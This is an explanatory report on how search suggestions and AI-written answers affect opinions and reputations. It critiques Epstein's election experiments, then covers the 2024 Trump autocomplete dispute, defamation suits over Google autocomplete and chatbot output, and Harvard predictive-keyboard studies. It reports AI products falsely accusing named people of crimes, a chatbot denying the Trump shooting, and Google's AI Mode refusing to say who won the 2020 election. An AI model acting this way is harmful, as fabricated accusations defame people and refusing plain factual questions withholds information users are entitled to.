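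In the fourth experiment, a negative suggestion drew a smaller share of clicks in longer lists, falling from 51 per cent in a list of two to 39 per cent in a list of four and 23 per cent in a list of eight. But people with shorter lists more often typed their own search. Epstein concluded that a list of four gives a search engine the most control, although the experiment tested only those three lengths. Google showed four suggestions on computers at the time and raised the number to ten in October 2017.

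Participants made all these clicks in response to a hypothetical question. In the first two experiments, they also saw the "scandal" and "office" lists on the same page, which would have drawn attention to the difference. Real suggestions appear briefly while someone is typing. When shown four suggestions, Epstein's participants clicked one 75 per cent of the time, but the manuscript cites an industry estimate that real users do so in about 23 per cent of searches. If a negative suggestion took 45 per cent of those clicks, it would account for about one search in ten. That could still be enough to keep it on the list through the feedback loop in query counts.

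### From a click to a vote

The last experiment combined suggestions with slanted results. In *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018) recruited 661 Americans and gave them basic information about two candidates for Australian prime minister. A control group went straight to slanted search results. Everyone else saw one candidate's name in the search bar, with four suggestions underneath.

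Clicking a positive suggestion led to results favouring the named candidate, while clicking a negative one led to results favouring the opponent. After reading for up to 15 minutes, participants gave their opinions and voting preferences again.

The 2018 paper and the manuscript of the 2024 paper give different figures. A minus sign means people moved away from the named candidate.

| Suggestions shown | Shift in the 2018 paper (661 people) | Shift in the 2024 manuscript (340 people) |
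|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 39.6% |
| Four positive | 35.6% | 48.9% |
| Three positive, one negative | 1.8% | −7.5% |
| Four negative | −43.4% | −40.5% |

The negative suggestion in the mixed list drew more than 40 per cent of clicks in the 2018 paper and 45.2 per cent in the manuscript. These figures appear to come from two separate runs, because Epstein and colleagues submitted their first summary to a conference on 19 September 2017, the same day that, according to the manuscript, they began collecting data from the 340 people. If so, the same team repeated the experiment and got the same pattern, though the shift for positive suggestions rose by 13 points.

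The effect happens in three steps. The suggestion attracts a click, the click determines which slanted results appear, and the pages behind those results change the person's opinion. The experimenters fixed the second step themselves, so that a negative suggestion in their search engine always led to results favouring the opponent.

The figures for the mixed list show how much depends on those results. In the later run, 54.8 per cent of that group clicked a positive suggestion and 45.2 per cent clicked the negative one. If only the results mattered, the expected shift would be the average of the all-positive and all-negative shifts, weighted by those clicks:

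0.548 × 48.9 − 0.452 × 40.5 ≈ 8.5 per cent

The observed shift was −7.5 per cent, but the group had only 84 people, so chance could easily explain the difference from the calculated shift. The same calculation for the 2018 paper, where 40 per cent of clicks were on the negative suggestion, gives a shift of about 4 per cent, compared with an observed 1.8 per cent. The results pages can account for the shifts without any direct influence from the suggestion's wording.

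To isolate that direct influence, an experiment would have to vary the suggestions and keep the results the same. An experiment to estimate the effect of a real search engine would instead have to show the pages the engine returns for each suggestion. A search for "Tim Kaine scandal" might bring up an accusation, a rebuttal or a report that there was no scandal. If the results were balanced whichever suggestion people clicked, the British experiment with alternating results implies little or no net shift.

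### The claim of 90 to 10

Epstein's best-known claim is that hiding one candidate's negative suggestions could turn an even split among undecided voters into 90 to 10. In 2018 Epstein and colleagues added the 35.6 per cent shift from positive suggestions to the 43.4 per cent shift from negative ones and got a winning margin of 79 points, or roughly 90 to 10. The manuscript of the 2024 paper instead adds 39.6 and 48.9 to get 88.5, "more than a 90/10 split".

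The later sum is a mistake because it adds the shift in the group that saw no suggestions to the shift in the group that saw only positive ones. Both groups moved in the same direction because they saw the same kind of slanted results, and their shifts can't be added to get the effect on one person.

No group in the later run reached a 90-to-10 split. The published percentages and significance tests imply that the favoured candidate's support rose from 48 to 67 (81 per cent) of the 83 people who saw no suggestions, and from 45 to 67 (74 per cent) of the 91 who saw only positive ones.

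The 2018 sum makes more sense because it compares the best and worst possible lists for one candidate. But no participant searched for both candidates, so the experiment couldn't show whether the two shifts would add up in the same person.

The later figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of hiding one candidate's negative suggestions. Suppose undecided voters start evenly split, and half look up one candidate while half look up the other. Those who look up the protected candidate see only positive suggestions, and about 74 in 100 choose that candidate. Those who look up the rival see four suggestions, one of them negative, and about 54 in 100 choose the protected candidate. Overall, undecided voters would favor the protected candidate 64 to 36, or 58 to 42 using the 2018 figures. Either would be a very large effect in a close election, if real searches worked like the experiment.

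Epstein also estimated that biased suggestions and results might have moved between 1.48 million and 2 million votes to Clinton in 2016. He started with 138.8 million voters and assumed that 20 per cent were undecided six months before the election. He then assumed that 60 to 80 per cent of the undecided voters looked up election issues online, that 23 per cent of those who did clicked suggestions, and that 40 per cent of those who clicked changed their vote.

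The last number is the increase in a candidate's support, but Epstein treats it as the share of people who switch. In the group he cites for it, the net gain was 22 people out of 91, or 24 per cent, which would lower the estimate to between 0.9 and 1.2 million. He also treats the 23 per cent, which is a share of searches, as a share of people. Above all, he assumes that Google's results were as slanted as Kadoodle's.

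### How far the results apply to real elections

The participants were unusually easy to influence because they knew little about the candidates. Epstein chose Australian candidates so that Americans would have no firm opinion of them, and excluded anyone who rated their familiarity with either candidate above 3 out of 10. Before searching, participants read about 140 words on each candidate. Undecided voters in a US presidential election have usually heard about both nominees for months, and may be undecided because of what they know.

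But familiarity with the candidates doesn't always protect people. In the British experiment without alerts, people who knew either candidate well moved less towards Cameron when the results favoured Cameron, but more towards Miliband when the results favoured Miliband. Epstein's manuscript reports that slanted results have moved both well-informed and poorly informed undecided voters, though the poorly informed tend to move further.

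Participants also had little information from other sources. Those in the British experiment were instructed not to use any other search engine until they had finished. In a real campaign, people hear from opponents, friends and news reports. Epstein argues that these sources roughly cancel each other out, while a dominant search engine has no competitor. That could be true of a voter who relies on Google for everything, but the alternating results suggest that opposing information can offset a slant when people see both.

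The experiments measured a stated voting preference minutes after the search, so they don't show whether the change would last until election day. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a 2025 paper from Epstein's institute, reported that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produced increasingly large shifts. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, also from 2025, extends this work to several online services. These papers support the idea that small pushes can add up when they all go the same way, though a real voter may be pushed in both directions.

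The title of the 2018 paper describes the shifts as happening "Without People's Awareness", but the later figures do not support this. In the 340-person run, 37 per cent of those who had seen suggestions appeared to notice bias in the search results. The researchers never asked whether anyone noticed bias in the suggestions. Epstein replies that occasionally mixing in results that favour the other candidate makes the slant much harder to spot, as earlier experiments showed.

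Epstein has accepted that the experiments overstate the everyday effect, telling the Daily Caller News Foundation that the measured figure is "likely the upper limit of that impact". Epstein and colleagues had given a similar warning about the British experiment because it used the most one-sided pages they could find and participants who were unlikely to have strong opinions. Epstein was far less cautious in his 2023 Senate testimony, where he said that Google alone could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes in the 2024 election if nobody monitored it.

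### Evidence from other researchers

The evidence linking search suggestions all the way to votes comes from Epstein's institute and has not been independently replicated. The Royal Society's *How search engines affect the information we find* (2022) noted that there was very little research on how autocomplete affects people.

The effect of slanted search rankings has more support. Researchers at Northeastern University worked on the British replication, and *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) lists 15 papers as full or partial replications. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022), the institute also found shifts from boxed and spoken answers.

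*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) provides the best independent evidence linking search queries to opinions. In 21 studies with 9,906 participants, Leung and Urminsky found that people's existing beliefs shape their search terms, and that search engines return narrow results matching those terms. As Scientific American reported, people who saw results for "nuclear energy is good" felt better about nuclear energy afterwards than those who saw results for "nuclear energy is bad". People who saw results about the health benefits of caffeine were more likely to choose a caffeinated drink than those who saw results about its risks.

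This makes Epstein's middle step more plausible. Ordinary differences in wording can lead to different results and then to different opinions, so a suggestion that changes the wording could change the opinion too. But Leung and Urminsky mostly attribute the wording to the searcher's own beliefs. Telling people their search terms were biased had only a small effect on their final opinions, so broader results may help more than advice to search carefully.

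### Missing suggestions about the Trump shooting

About two weeks after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania in July 2024, people noticed that Google completed "attempted assassination of tr" with references to other presidents, including Harry Truman. "President donald" produced "president donald duck" and "president donald regan". According to the Associated Press' *Google autocomplete results around Trump lead to claims of election interference* (2024), posts by prominent people accusing Google of interference drew more than a million likes and shares. Fortune (2024) quoted Donald Trump Jr. calling it "intentional election interference".

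Google said it had taken no manual action and that its filter against predictions of political violence was out of date before the shooting. In its letter to Senator Marshall, quoted by Fox Business, the company admitted that these systems had "led to an inadequate user experience". Marshall demanded that Google's executives testify under oath.

By 30 July, typing "attempted assassination of" brought up Trump's name, but adding "tr" to the search made it disappear again. That fits a faulty filter better than a plan to hide the event. Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that suggestions based on search counts over a long period might also have missed the news, but Google's boost for trending searches makes the violence filter a more likely cause. Joachims and Michael Ekstrand of Drexel University both said that outsiders would find it extremely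 difficult to prove political bias in such a complex system.

Epstein's experiments give little reason to think these missing suggestions moved many votes. In the experiments, votes shifted because people read slanted pages, whereas anyone who typed a full search about the shooting got extensive and relevant results. The missing suggestions may have led fewer people to search for the shooting, but the screenshots couldn't show whether they did.

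In August the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee opened an investigation that also covered Meta's chatbot (*Comer Seeks Information from Google and Meta on Potential Censorship*, 2024). When a user asked whether the shooting was fictional, the chatbot had answered that there was "no real assassination attempt on Donald Trump". This was a more serious failure than Google's, because the user got a false answer instead of an incomplete list of suggestions.

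A similar dispute arose in October 2026, when Google's AI Mode refused to tell users in the United States who had won the 2020 presidential election. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) reported that journalists got the correct answer from AI Mode when they connected through other countries, and from Google's separate Gemini app. Google called the refusal a technical gap, which outsiders again could not check. Searchers in 2024 could ignore the suggestions and finish typing, but AI Mode users had already asked the full question and still got no answer.

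## Defamation suits over search suggestions and chatbots

Since about 2010, people whose names Google completed with words like "fraud" have sued the company in several countries. Judges in these suits must decide whether a suggestion states anything about the person, whether the statement is Google's or its users', and when Google becomes liable for it. Google usually argues that it only predicts what people will type, so a suggestion accuses nobody, its content comes from earlier searchers, and Google has no reason to check it beforehand. Courts have disagreed about how much of this defence to accept, and the same arguments have come up again in suits over false answers from chatbots.

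### The German ruling of 2013

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH), addressed all of these points in *Google “Autocomplete”* on 14 May 2013. The claimants were a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics, and its founder, identified in the published judgment as R.S. In May 2010 R.S. typed his full name into Google's German site and saw the suggestions "Scientology" and "Betrug" ("fraud"). He said that he had no connection with Scientology, that nobody had investigated him for fraud, and that no search result linked him with either.

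German law gives people a general right of personality, which protects their reputation among other things, and gives companies a version of that right. R.S. and the company asked for a ban on the suggestions and for their legal costs, and R.S. also asked for compensation.

The plaintiffs lost twice in Cologne. The appeal judges held that a suggestion means only that earlier users typed the words together, or that the words appear somewhere in the linked pages. Because that was true, they reasoned, R.S. had to tolerate it. He had submitted a survey of how people understand suggestions and asked the court to commission another from an expert. The judges refused because they counted themselves among the average users whose understanding mattered.

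The BGH disagreed about what users understand. It reasoned that people who type a name expect the suggested words to relate to that person, or at least think they might. Google builds the feature to be useful and puts frequent combinations first because these often reflect a real connection. A reader would therefore take "R.S. fraud" to mean that R.S. had some factual link with fraud. Even to a reader with no precise criminal offence in mind, the word at least suggests that R.S. cheated someone.

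Like the Cologne judges, the BGH relied on its own idea of a typical user. Its ruling settles the suggestion's legal meaning, but it isn't evidence that anyone who saw the suggestion came to distrust R.S.

The BGH held that the link between the words came directly from Google, because Google's program had analysed the searches, joined the words and offered them to users. The company therefore couldn't rely on the rules that limit a website's liability for what other people post. WILMap's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, a summary in Stanford University's database of internet liability cases, says the ruling treated Google as a creator of content rather than an intermediary.

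The BGH held that Google was liable only if it had failed to take reasonable precautions, not as soon as the words appeared. Developing the software was a lawful business, and a damaging combination could arise only through what users typed. Checking every suggestion in advance would make a fast search aid impossible or unreasonably difficult to run. A filter might be necessary for some material, such as child pornography, but no filter could catch every false insinuation about a person.

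The BGH concluded that a search engine normally has to check a suggestion only once it knows of the violation. If the person affected reports an unlawful suggestion, the company must prevent such violations in future. Jones Day's *Two Interesting German Decisions on Internet Law* calls this "notice and take down", the usual name for a rule requiring a company to remove unlawful material after a complaint, although the duty to prevent future violations goes further than a single deletion.

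Google's German spokesman, Kay Oberbeck, said the company did not understand why it should be responsible for its users' search terms, as Wünsch (2013) reported in *Google don't complete*. But he welcomed the finding that Google need not check every term beforehand.

### What Google did after the complaint

The BGH had assumed for the purposes of the appeal that R.S.'s account was true, and it sent the case back to Cologne. The appeal court there ruled again on 8 April 2014, this time treating the two suggestions differently. *Google Obliged to Delete “Autocomplete” Entries* (Raab, 2014) explains that the judges banned the suggestion "Scientology" because of how Google had responded when R.S. emailed on 4 May 2010 asking it to delete the term. Google replied nine days later that its software created the suggestions automatically and that it could not meet individual requests.

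The judges did not ban the "fraud" suggestion, because they held that Google had done its duty by removing it quickly. The outcomes for the two suggestions differed only because of how Google responded. By R.S.'s account both were false, and "fraud" was arguably the more damaging. The judges awarded him no compensation for either, because they did not consider Google seriously at fault.

A later Cologne case concerned how thorough a removal has to be. On 26 November 2014 the city's regional court issued an interim injunction over the suggestions "fraud" and "suspected fraud". According to LHR, the claimant's law firm, Google had changed the suggestions after a complaint, but "fraud" still appeared if the user typed "b" after the name. The court did not accept this partial removal as sufficient.

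The best-known German claimant was Bettina Wulff, whose husband Christian had been the country's president. Google completed her name with "escort" and "red light district". She sued in Hamburg in 2012, when the case law favoured Google. Website Boosting's *Rufmord 2.0* (2012) cites a Munich appeal court ruling that had dismissed an online business directory's claim over "fraud" and "rip-off".

The Hamburg court paused Wulff's suit to wait for the BGH to rule, according to Dispute Resolution Germany, a blog by a lawyer whose firm acted for one side in the R.S. case. She and Google settled in January 2015, so no court ruled on the suggestions for her name. By then, her suit had set off a wide public debate, and news reports had repeated the words she wanted removed.

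A complaint doesn't guarantee removal, because the suggestion must also be unlawful. In a case reported in the German law journal *Computer und Recht* as *OLG Frankfurt* (2023), a businessman objected when Google completed his name with "bankrott" (bankrupt). The Frankfurt appeal court refused to order its removal. It found the word too vague to state a definite fact, and some of his companies had been insolvent.

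### How courts elsewhere decided

Five weeks after the BGH ruling, France's highest civil court reached the opposite conclusion. An insurance broker, Lyonnaise de Garantie, had sued because Google suggested "escroc" (crook) after its name. The French judges held that the suggestion came from a purely automatic process with random results, so Google had not intended to make the statement or to give the words a meaning of their own. The BGH had instead considered what a reader would understand. The operator of an automated system will usually escape liability if its intention is decisive, but often won't if the reader's understanding is.

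Courts in Italy and Japan also reached conflicting decisions. A Milan court ordered Google in 2011 to stop completing a businessman's name with the Italian words for "fraud" and "fraudster", but Dispute Resolution Germany notes that Google won an Italian case in March 2013 and lost a Japanese one the following month. The Tokyo court awarded 300,000 yen, then about $3,000, to a man whose name Google had linked with crimes he said he hadn't committed, but an appeal court overturned that decision in January 2014.

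In Hong Kong, Albert Yeung, the founder of an entertainment and property group, sued Google over search suggestions that linked him with triads, the city's criminal gangs. Google asked the court to end the case at the outset, arguing it was a passive carrier of other people's words. In August 2014 Judge Marlene Ng refused, finding a good arguable case that Google had published the suggestions. She did not decide whether they defamed Yeung.

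The Australian High Court made a similar preliminary ruling in 2018. A gunman had wounded Michael Trkulja in a Melbourne restaurant in 2004. Trkulja sued Google over image results that showed him among gangsters and suggestions such as "michael trkulja criminal". A lower court had thrown the case out as hopeless. The High Court restored it because the material could convey a defamatory meaning and Google had, strongly arguably, published that material.

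Janice Duffy, a researcher in Adelaide, sued Google over search results and suggestions that said she stalked psychics. The results showed extracts from a complaints website, and the suggestions included "janice duffy psychic stalker". Google did not act within a reasonable time after she complained. In 2015 the South Australian Supreme Court held it liable as a publisher and awarded her A$100,000. Google lost its appeal in 2017.

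Liability in Duffy's case began at the same point as in R.S.'s, but under a different legal rule. Australian law treats a company that helps spread someone else's words, such as a newsagent, as a publisher, but gives it a defence until it knows or should know what they contain. In 2022 the High Court narrowed the definition of publishing, holding that Google does not publish a newspaper article merely by linking to it. A search suggestion appears in full on Google's own page, so the ruling doesn't clearly protect Google there.

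### Section 230 in the United States

American claimants face an obstacle that R.S. and Duffy did not. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A service keeps this protection even if it receives a complaint about a user's post, knows the post is false and leaves it up.

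The law does not protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information at issue. Colin O'Kroley, a Texan, argued that Google was partly responsible for a search extract from a list of court cases. The extract ran the end of one entry, which mentioned indecency with a child, into the next, which named him. A federal appeals court rejected his claim in 2016 because automatically trimming another site's text did not make Google its creator.

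On that reasoning, a suggestion that repeats users' queries word for word probably counts as other people's information. A suggestion that software assembles from word patterns is harder to classify, and a chatbot's answer is harder still. If nobody else wrote a sentence accusing someone of a crime, the company can hardly argue that someone else provided it. At a 2023 hearing in another case, Gonzalez v. Google, Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230.

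### Chatbots that accuse people of crimes

So far, American courts have mostly applied ordinary defamation law to chatbots' false statements. The case that went furthest, Walters v. OpenAI, arose in 2023 after the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, of embezzling money as the group's treasurer. Walters had never held that post, and the lawsuit had nothing to do with him.

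A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it, and he had a copy of the real complaint. He never believed ChatGPT's accusation, and the judge held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact.

Walters also had to show that OpenAI was at fault. He argued in effect that the company was negligent to release a system it knew made mistakes. The judge replied that this standard would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters also could not show that he had been harmed.

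The ruling protects OpenAI less than its win suggests, because almost everything about Riehl's situation favoured the company. A landlord who asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant may have no original document to check the answer against, and may reject the tenant without telling anyone why.

Several other disputes have reached the courts or come close. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey, examined five of them and found that no court had awarded damages against an AI company in any by 15 November 2026. The table adds the cases of James Keene and two Munich publishers, both over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results.

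| Dispute | What the AI product allegedly said | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Walters embezzled from a gun-rights group | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Activist Robby Starbuck took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol | Settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Starbuck committed sexual assault, among other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
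| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Minnesota's attorney general was suing the solar company | Back in state court since January 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | Keene was serving life for murder | Amended complaint filed in October 2026 |
| Publishers v. Google, Munich | The publishers ran scams | Interim injunction in May 2026, not final |
| Brian Hood and OpenAI | The Australian mayor went to prison for bribery | Hood never sued |

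Hood had in fact helped to expose the bribery. He gave OpenAI 28 days to correct ChatGPT but had dropped the matter by February 2024, mainly because of the cost of a lawsuit. OpenAI changed what its newer model wrote about him and made an older one return an error message. He got a correction without a court ruling, but the error message also blocked accurate answers about him.

No court ordered a payment in Walters or Starbuck v. Meta, though Starbuck's settlement included a role advising Meta on political bias and false output. His suit against Google raises the question of what a company knew. In American law, a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A chatbot has no knowledge in that sense, so claimants have to focus on what the people who built and ran it knew or disregarded.

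Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately biased its model against him, and says he learned this from the chatbot. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this unusual attempt to prove actual malice. Judge Meghan Adams called the theory sensational but declined to reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. She would not yet rule out that the software "can review and understand its own programming", according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

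The chatbot's explanation is weak evidence because it was generated in the same way as the accusations. Starbuck has to argue that the chatbot's statements about him were invented but its statement about Google was reliable. Google's internal records could show whether anyone biased the model, and the ruling gives Starbuck a chance to ask for them.

Keene, an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, bases his claim of malice on complaints he made to Google. He alleges that in May 2025 Google stated that he was serving life without parole, and later that he had murdered three women. The details match Larry Hall, the prisoner whose confession Keene tried to obtain, so the software probably confused the two men.

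Keene says he complained twice that May and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his claim that on 15 June 2026, more than a year after his first complaint, an AI Overview was again describing him as serving a life sentence. Other Overviews allegedly called him a drug and gun dealer in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. Judge Thomas Durkin had let part of his suit proceed that September. If Keene can prove these allegations, Google will find it hard to say it didn't know of the problem.

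Wolf River's suit could provide evidence that false output changed what readers did, which the other suits mostly lack. The company says that customers cancelled contracts after seeing the claim about the attorney general, and a letter served with its complaint put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. A federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts because Google had moved it to federal court too late, and 報新聞 found no ruling on the substance by mid-November. If the case reaches trial, the company will have to show that customers left because of the AI Overview.

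### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

German courts have gone further, though so far in urgent proceedings that do not finally settle the cases. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court barred xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from repeating a false claim by its chatbot Grok that the campaign group Campact lived on taxpayers' money. In 2026 a Munich court considered an AI Overview alongside the 2013 ruling on suggestions.

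In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the Munich Regional Court sided with two related publishing companies. When someone typed the name of their online shop, Google suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). Anyone who accepted the suggestion on 20 January 2026 got an AI Overview that began, in translation, "Yes," and said the business was known for dubious practices. The overview described subscription traps and unanswered letters and advised readers on what to do.

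The AI had confused the publishers with other companies. One of its sources was a law firm's warning about an unrelated business, and none of the linked pages connected the publishers to that business.

The publishers sent Google a complaint on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. On 24 February Google asked for more information. According to an English translation of the judgment in PPC Land (2026), later AI Overviews contained a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

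Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that the 2013 ruling protected it until it learned of an obvious violation. The judges replied that a suggestion offers the user a question, whereas the AI Overview had written an answer. It summarised and assessed the sources in its own words and added a connection that none of them contained. The judges treated the AI Overview as Google's own statement and held Google directly liable for it.

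They also pointed out that the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never accused them of anything. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the victim of a false statement that took some investigation to disprove might have nobody to sue.

The BGH had excused search engines from checking suggestions in advance partly because such checks would make the feature unworkable. The Munich judges did not apply this reasoning to AI Overviews, since people can search the web without them and Google can compare an AI Overview with the pages it draws on. They left open whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained anyway.

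The judgment is not final. Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal, as Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

Some of the Munich court's reasoning fits a standalone chatbot less well. Google could switch off AI Overviews and still have a search engine, but Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that the generated answer is usually a chatbot's whole service. A chatbot may also answer without looking anything up, so the company has no source pages to check the answer against. But such an answer is even more clearly the company's own, because it comes without a list of links to other people's work.

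### Which defences still work

Google's strongest defence of its search suggestions was that they were automated, but that argument is much weaker for full sentences. Google could truthfully say that other people had searched for a person's name with "fraud", even if the accusation was false. Nobody had typed the statement that Keene was serving life for murder, so Google can't present it as a record of what users wanted to know. It can still say that AI Overviews are meant to reflect what is on the web. That defence would be stronger if the AI had accurately summarised a false newspaper report, but that isn't what happened in Munich.

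A French court that followed the 2013 ruling might still excuse the company because it never intended to make the statement. But the French judges also reasoned that the suggested words had no independent meaning, and "Yes, this company is known for dubious practices" plainly has one.

Notice still matters with language models, but a company will find it harder to act on. Google could remove "fraud" from the list under a person's name, although the Cologne case about the letter "b" shows that even this took some care. A language model can express the same accusation in many ways and can produce a different one later. Google told the Munich court that its system had since changed and no longer showed the disputed text. The judges still found a risk of repetition because, even by Google's account, nobody could be sure the text would not return.

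Notice also depends on the victim finding out about the statement. Anyone, including R.S. himself, could see the suggestions by typing his name. A chatbot gives its answer to one person, perhaps drawing on that person's earlier messages, and the person the answer describes may never learn of it. In most countries the claimant must also prove that somebody else received the statement, so asking a chatbot about oneself is not enough. Keene's complaint lists people who he says saw the same or similar results. 報新聞 advises people in this position to save screenshots of the answer with the date, the name of the service and the question.

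Courts have so far treated disclaimers differently. Disclaimers helped OpenAI defend itself against Walters's suit, because ChatGPT had told Riehl about a specific problem with the document he was asking about. In Keene's case, Google argued that a note that AI "may include mistakes" meant its AI Overviews were not statements of fact. Durkin declined to decide this at an early stage because the two sides disputed whether the note had appeared.

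In Munich, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges compared the AI Overview to a newspaper headline, which can defame someone even if the article corrects it. They added that the feature would be of little use if everyone had to check each answer. UTS (2026) notes that users could reach this answer by following Google's suggestion to add "scam" to the search, so the company had supplied both the question and the affirmative answer.

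The experimental evidence also supports the Munich judges. In the British election experiment, a banner warning of slanted results only partly protected people, and a general note about mistakes gives readers even less information because it doesn't identify which statement is wrong.

### What defamation law cannot reach

A defamation claim needs an identifiable victim. R.S. could sue over "fraud", and the Munich publishers could sue because the AI Overviews named them. Courts generally reject claims by members of a group as large as women, so an individual woman can't sue because Google completes "why are women so" with "controlling". Most of the stereotypes that auditors have found therefore fall outside defamation law, however many people read them.

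The statement must also damage someone's reputation. The court refused to ban the claim that the Munich publishers worked with a particular debt-collection company. Working with debt collectors is not disreputable, so the publishers had to show that the claim was false, and they hadn't. The court also refused to ban the general impression that the publishers sold subscriptions dishonestly, because the AI Overviews did not say this explicitly and the court would not forbid a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves.

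Defamation law also offers no remedy for a slanted selection of true statements. Suppose a search engine suggests real scandals for one candidate and hides equally real scandals for the other. The first candidate can't sue over accurate suggestions, and the second has no reason to complain. Voters are the most affected, but they can't sue either, because the suggestions don't defame them. The same problem arises when a chatbot gives better arguments for one side of a debate, or a writing assistant keeps proposing phrases in favour of one policy.

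A claimant can win without showing that false output changed many people's minds. R.S. won a ban on the suggestion "Scientology" without anyone measuring what searchers believed, and the Munich judges banned several claims without asking how many customers had read them. A court can order the removal of a sentence about a named company, but if a model moves millions of readers slightly towards one opinion, there may be no false sentence to remove and no one with a right to sue.

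The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, whether or not anyone has been defamed. To do that, they first need to know how much their systems influence people, and they have to learn this from experiments rather than lawsuits.

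## Harvard experiments with predictive keyboards

Between 2016 and 2020 Kenneth Arnold, then a doctoral student at Harvard, and several colleagues ran the first controlled experiments on whether a keyboard's suggestions change what people write. Researchers had mostly tested keyboards by giving people a text to copy and measuring their speed and errors. Those tests could not detect this kind of influence because the content was already decided. The language models in Arnold's keyboards were far weaker than today's, so the results are weak evidence about current products. They are still useful because they isolate the effect of the suggestions on people doing the same task.

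### Single words and phrases

*On Suggesting Phrases vs. Predicting Words for Mobile Text Composition* (Arnold, Gajos and Kalai, 2016) describes an experiment in which 20 students reviewed restaurants they had visited. For half the reviews, the keyboard suggested three single words, as phones do. For the other half, it also previewed the five words most likely to follow each suggestion. Tapping a suggestion button repeatedly inserted the same phrase on both keyboards, so they differed only in whether writers could see the phrase before inserting it.

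With previews, writers entered 45 per cent of their words by tapping suggestions, compared with 28 per cent without. They also chose different words. In reviews written with previews, 63 per cent of the words were being suggested when the writer tapped or typed them, compared with 51 per cent in the other reviews. Writing was no faster with previews, because people spent longer reading before and after they tapped. These figures come from only 61 reviews by 16 students, after Arnold and colleagues excluded reviews that consisted almost entirely of tapped suggestions.

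The researchers concluded that people treat single words as predictions of what they are about to type, and phrases as suggestions about what to say. Google has used both terms for its search completions, and on this evidence "suggestion" fits better as the offered text gets longer.

### A positive slant in restaurant reviews

*Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2018) then examined whether a slant in the suggestions carries over into the writing. Online reviews are mostly favourable, averaging 3.59 stars out of 5 for restaurants on Yelp and 4.16 for products on Amazon, so a model trained on them will tend to suggest praise. Arnold and colleagues removed this imbalance by training their model on equal numbers of Yelp reviews at each star rating.

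The model's suggestions still leaned positive. The researchers simulated someone retyping existing reviews and asked online workers which was more positive, the phrase the model suggested or the words the reviewer had written. At the start of a sentence, the workers picked the suggestion in 164 of 263 cases. In mid-sentence, where the words already typed limit what can follow, they picked it in 112 of the 184 pairs in which they saw a difference. Single-word suggestions showed no clear lean.

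Arnold and colleagues weren't sure of the reason. One-star reviews were longer on average (147 words against 115), so positive reviews did not supply more text. But even a one-star review can contain a phrase like "a friend recommended this to me", and some begin with praise. Equal numbers of positive and negative reviews therefore don't guarantee equal numbers of positive and negative phrases.

For the main experiment, the researchers built one keyboard that leaned further towards praise and another that leaned away from it. At each point the software took the 20 likeliest next words and the 20 likeliest phrases beginning with each, which gave 400 candidates. A second program estimated how probable it was that each phrase came from a five-star review, or from a one-star review for the negative keyboard. The software started with the three likeliest phrases and swapped them for more slanted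 ones, but only if the new phrase was still plausible in context:

P(new phrase | text so far) ≥ e⁻¹ × P(old phrase | text so far), where e⁻¹ is about 0.37.

This limit kept the suggestions relevant and grammatical, but it also kept the slant mild. On a scale from −1 to 1, Google's sentiment software rated the positive keyboard's phrases 0.23 on average and the negative keyboard's phrases 0.07, which is still slightly positive.

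Thirty-eight people each wrote four restaurant reviews, two with each keyboard, for a total of 152. They had chosen the restaurants and given them star ratings before writing. The researchers called the suggestions "shortcuts" so that people would not take them as advice on what to write. Online workers then scored the positive content of every sentence as 0 (none), 1 (vague) or 2 (clear).

Reviews written with the positive keyboard averaged 1.22, and those written with the negative keyboard averaged 0.98. The gap is about 77 per cent of the difference associated with the writer giving one more star. The amount of negative content did not differ significantly, perhaps because neither keyboard suggested much criticism.

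The writers also rated the restaurants again afterwards. Their ratings rose by 0.27 stars after the positive keyboard and 0.10 after the negative one, but the difference was not significant either. The slant therefore affected what people wrote without detectably changing their opinions of the restaurants, though 38 people are too few to rule out a small change.

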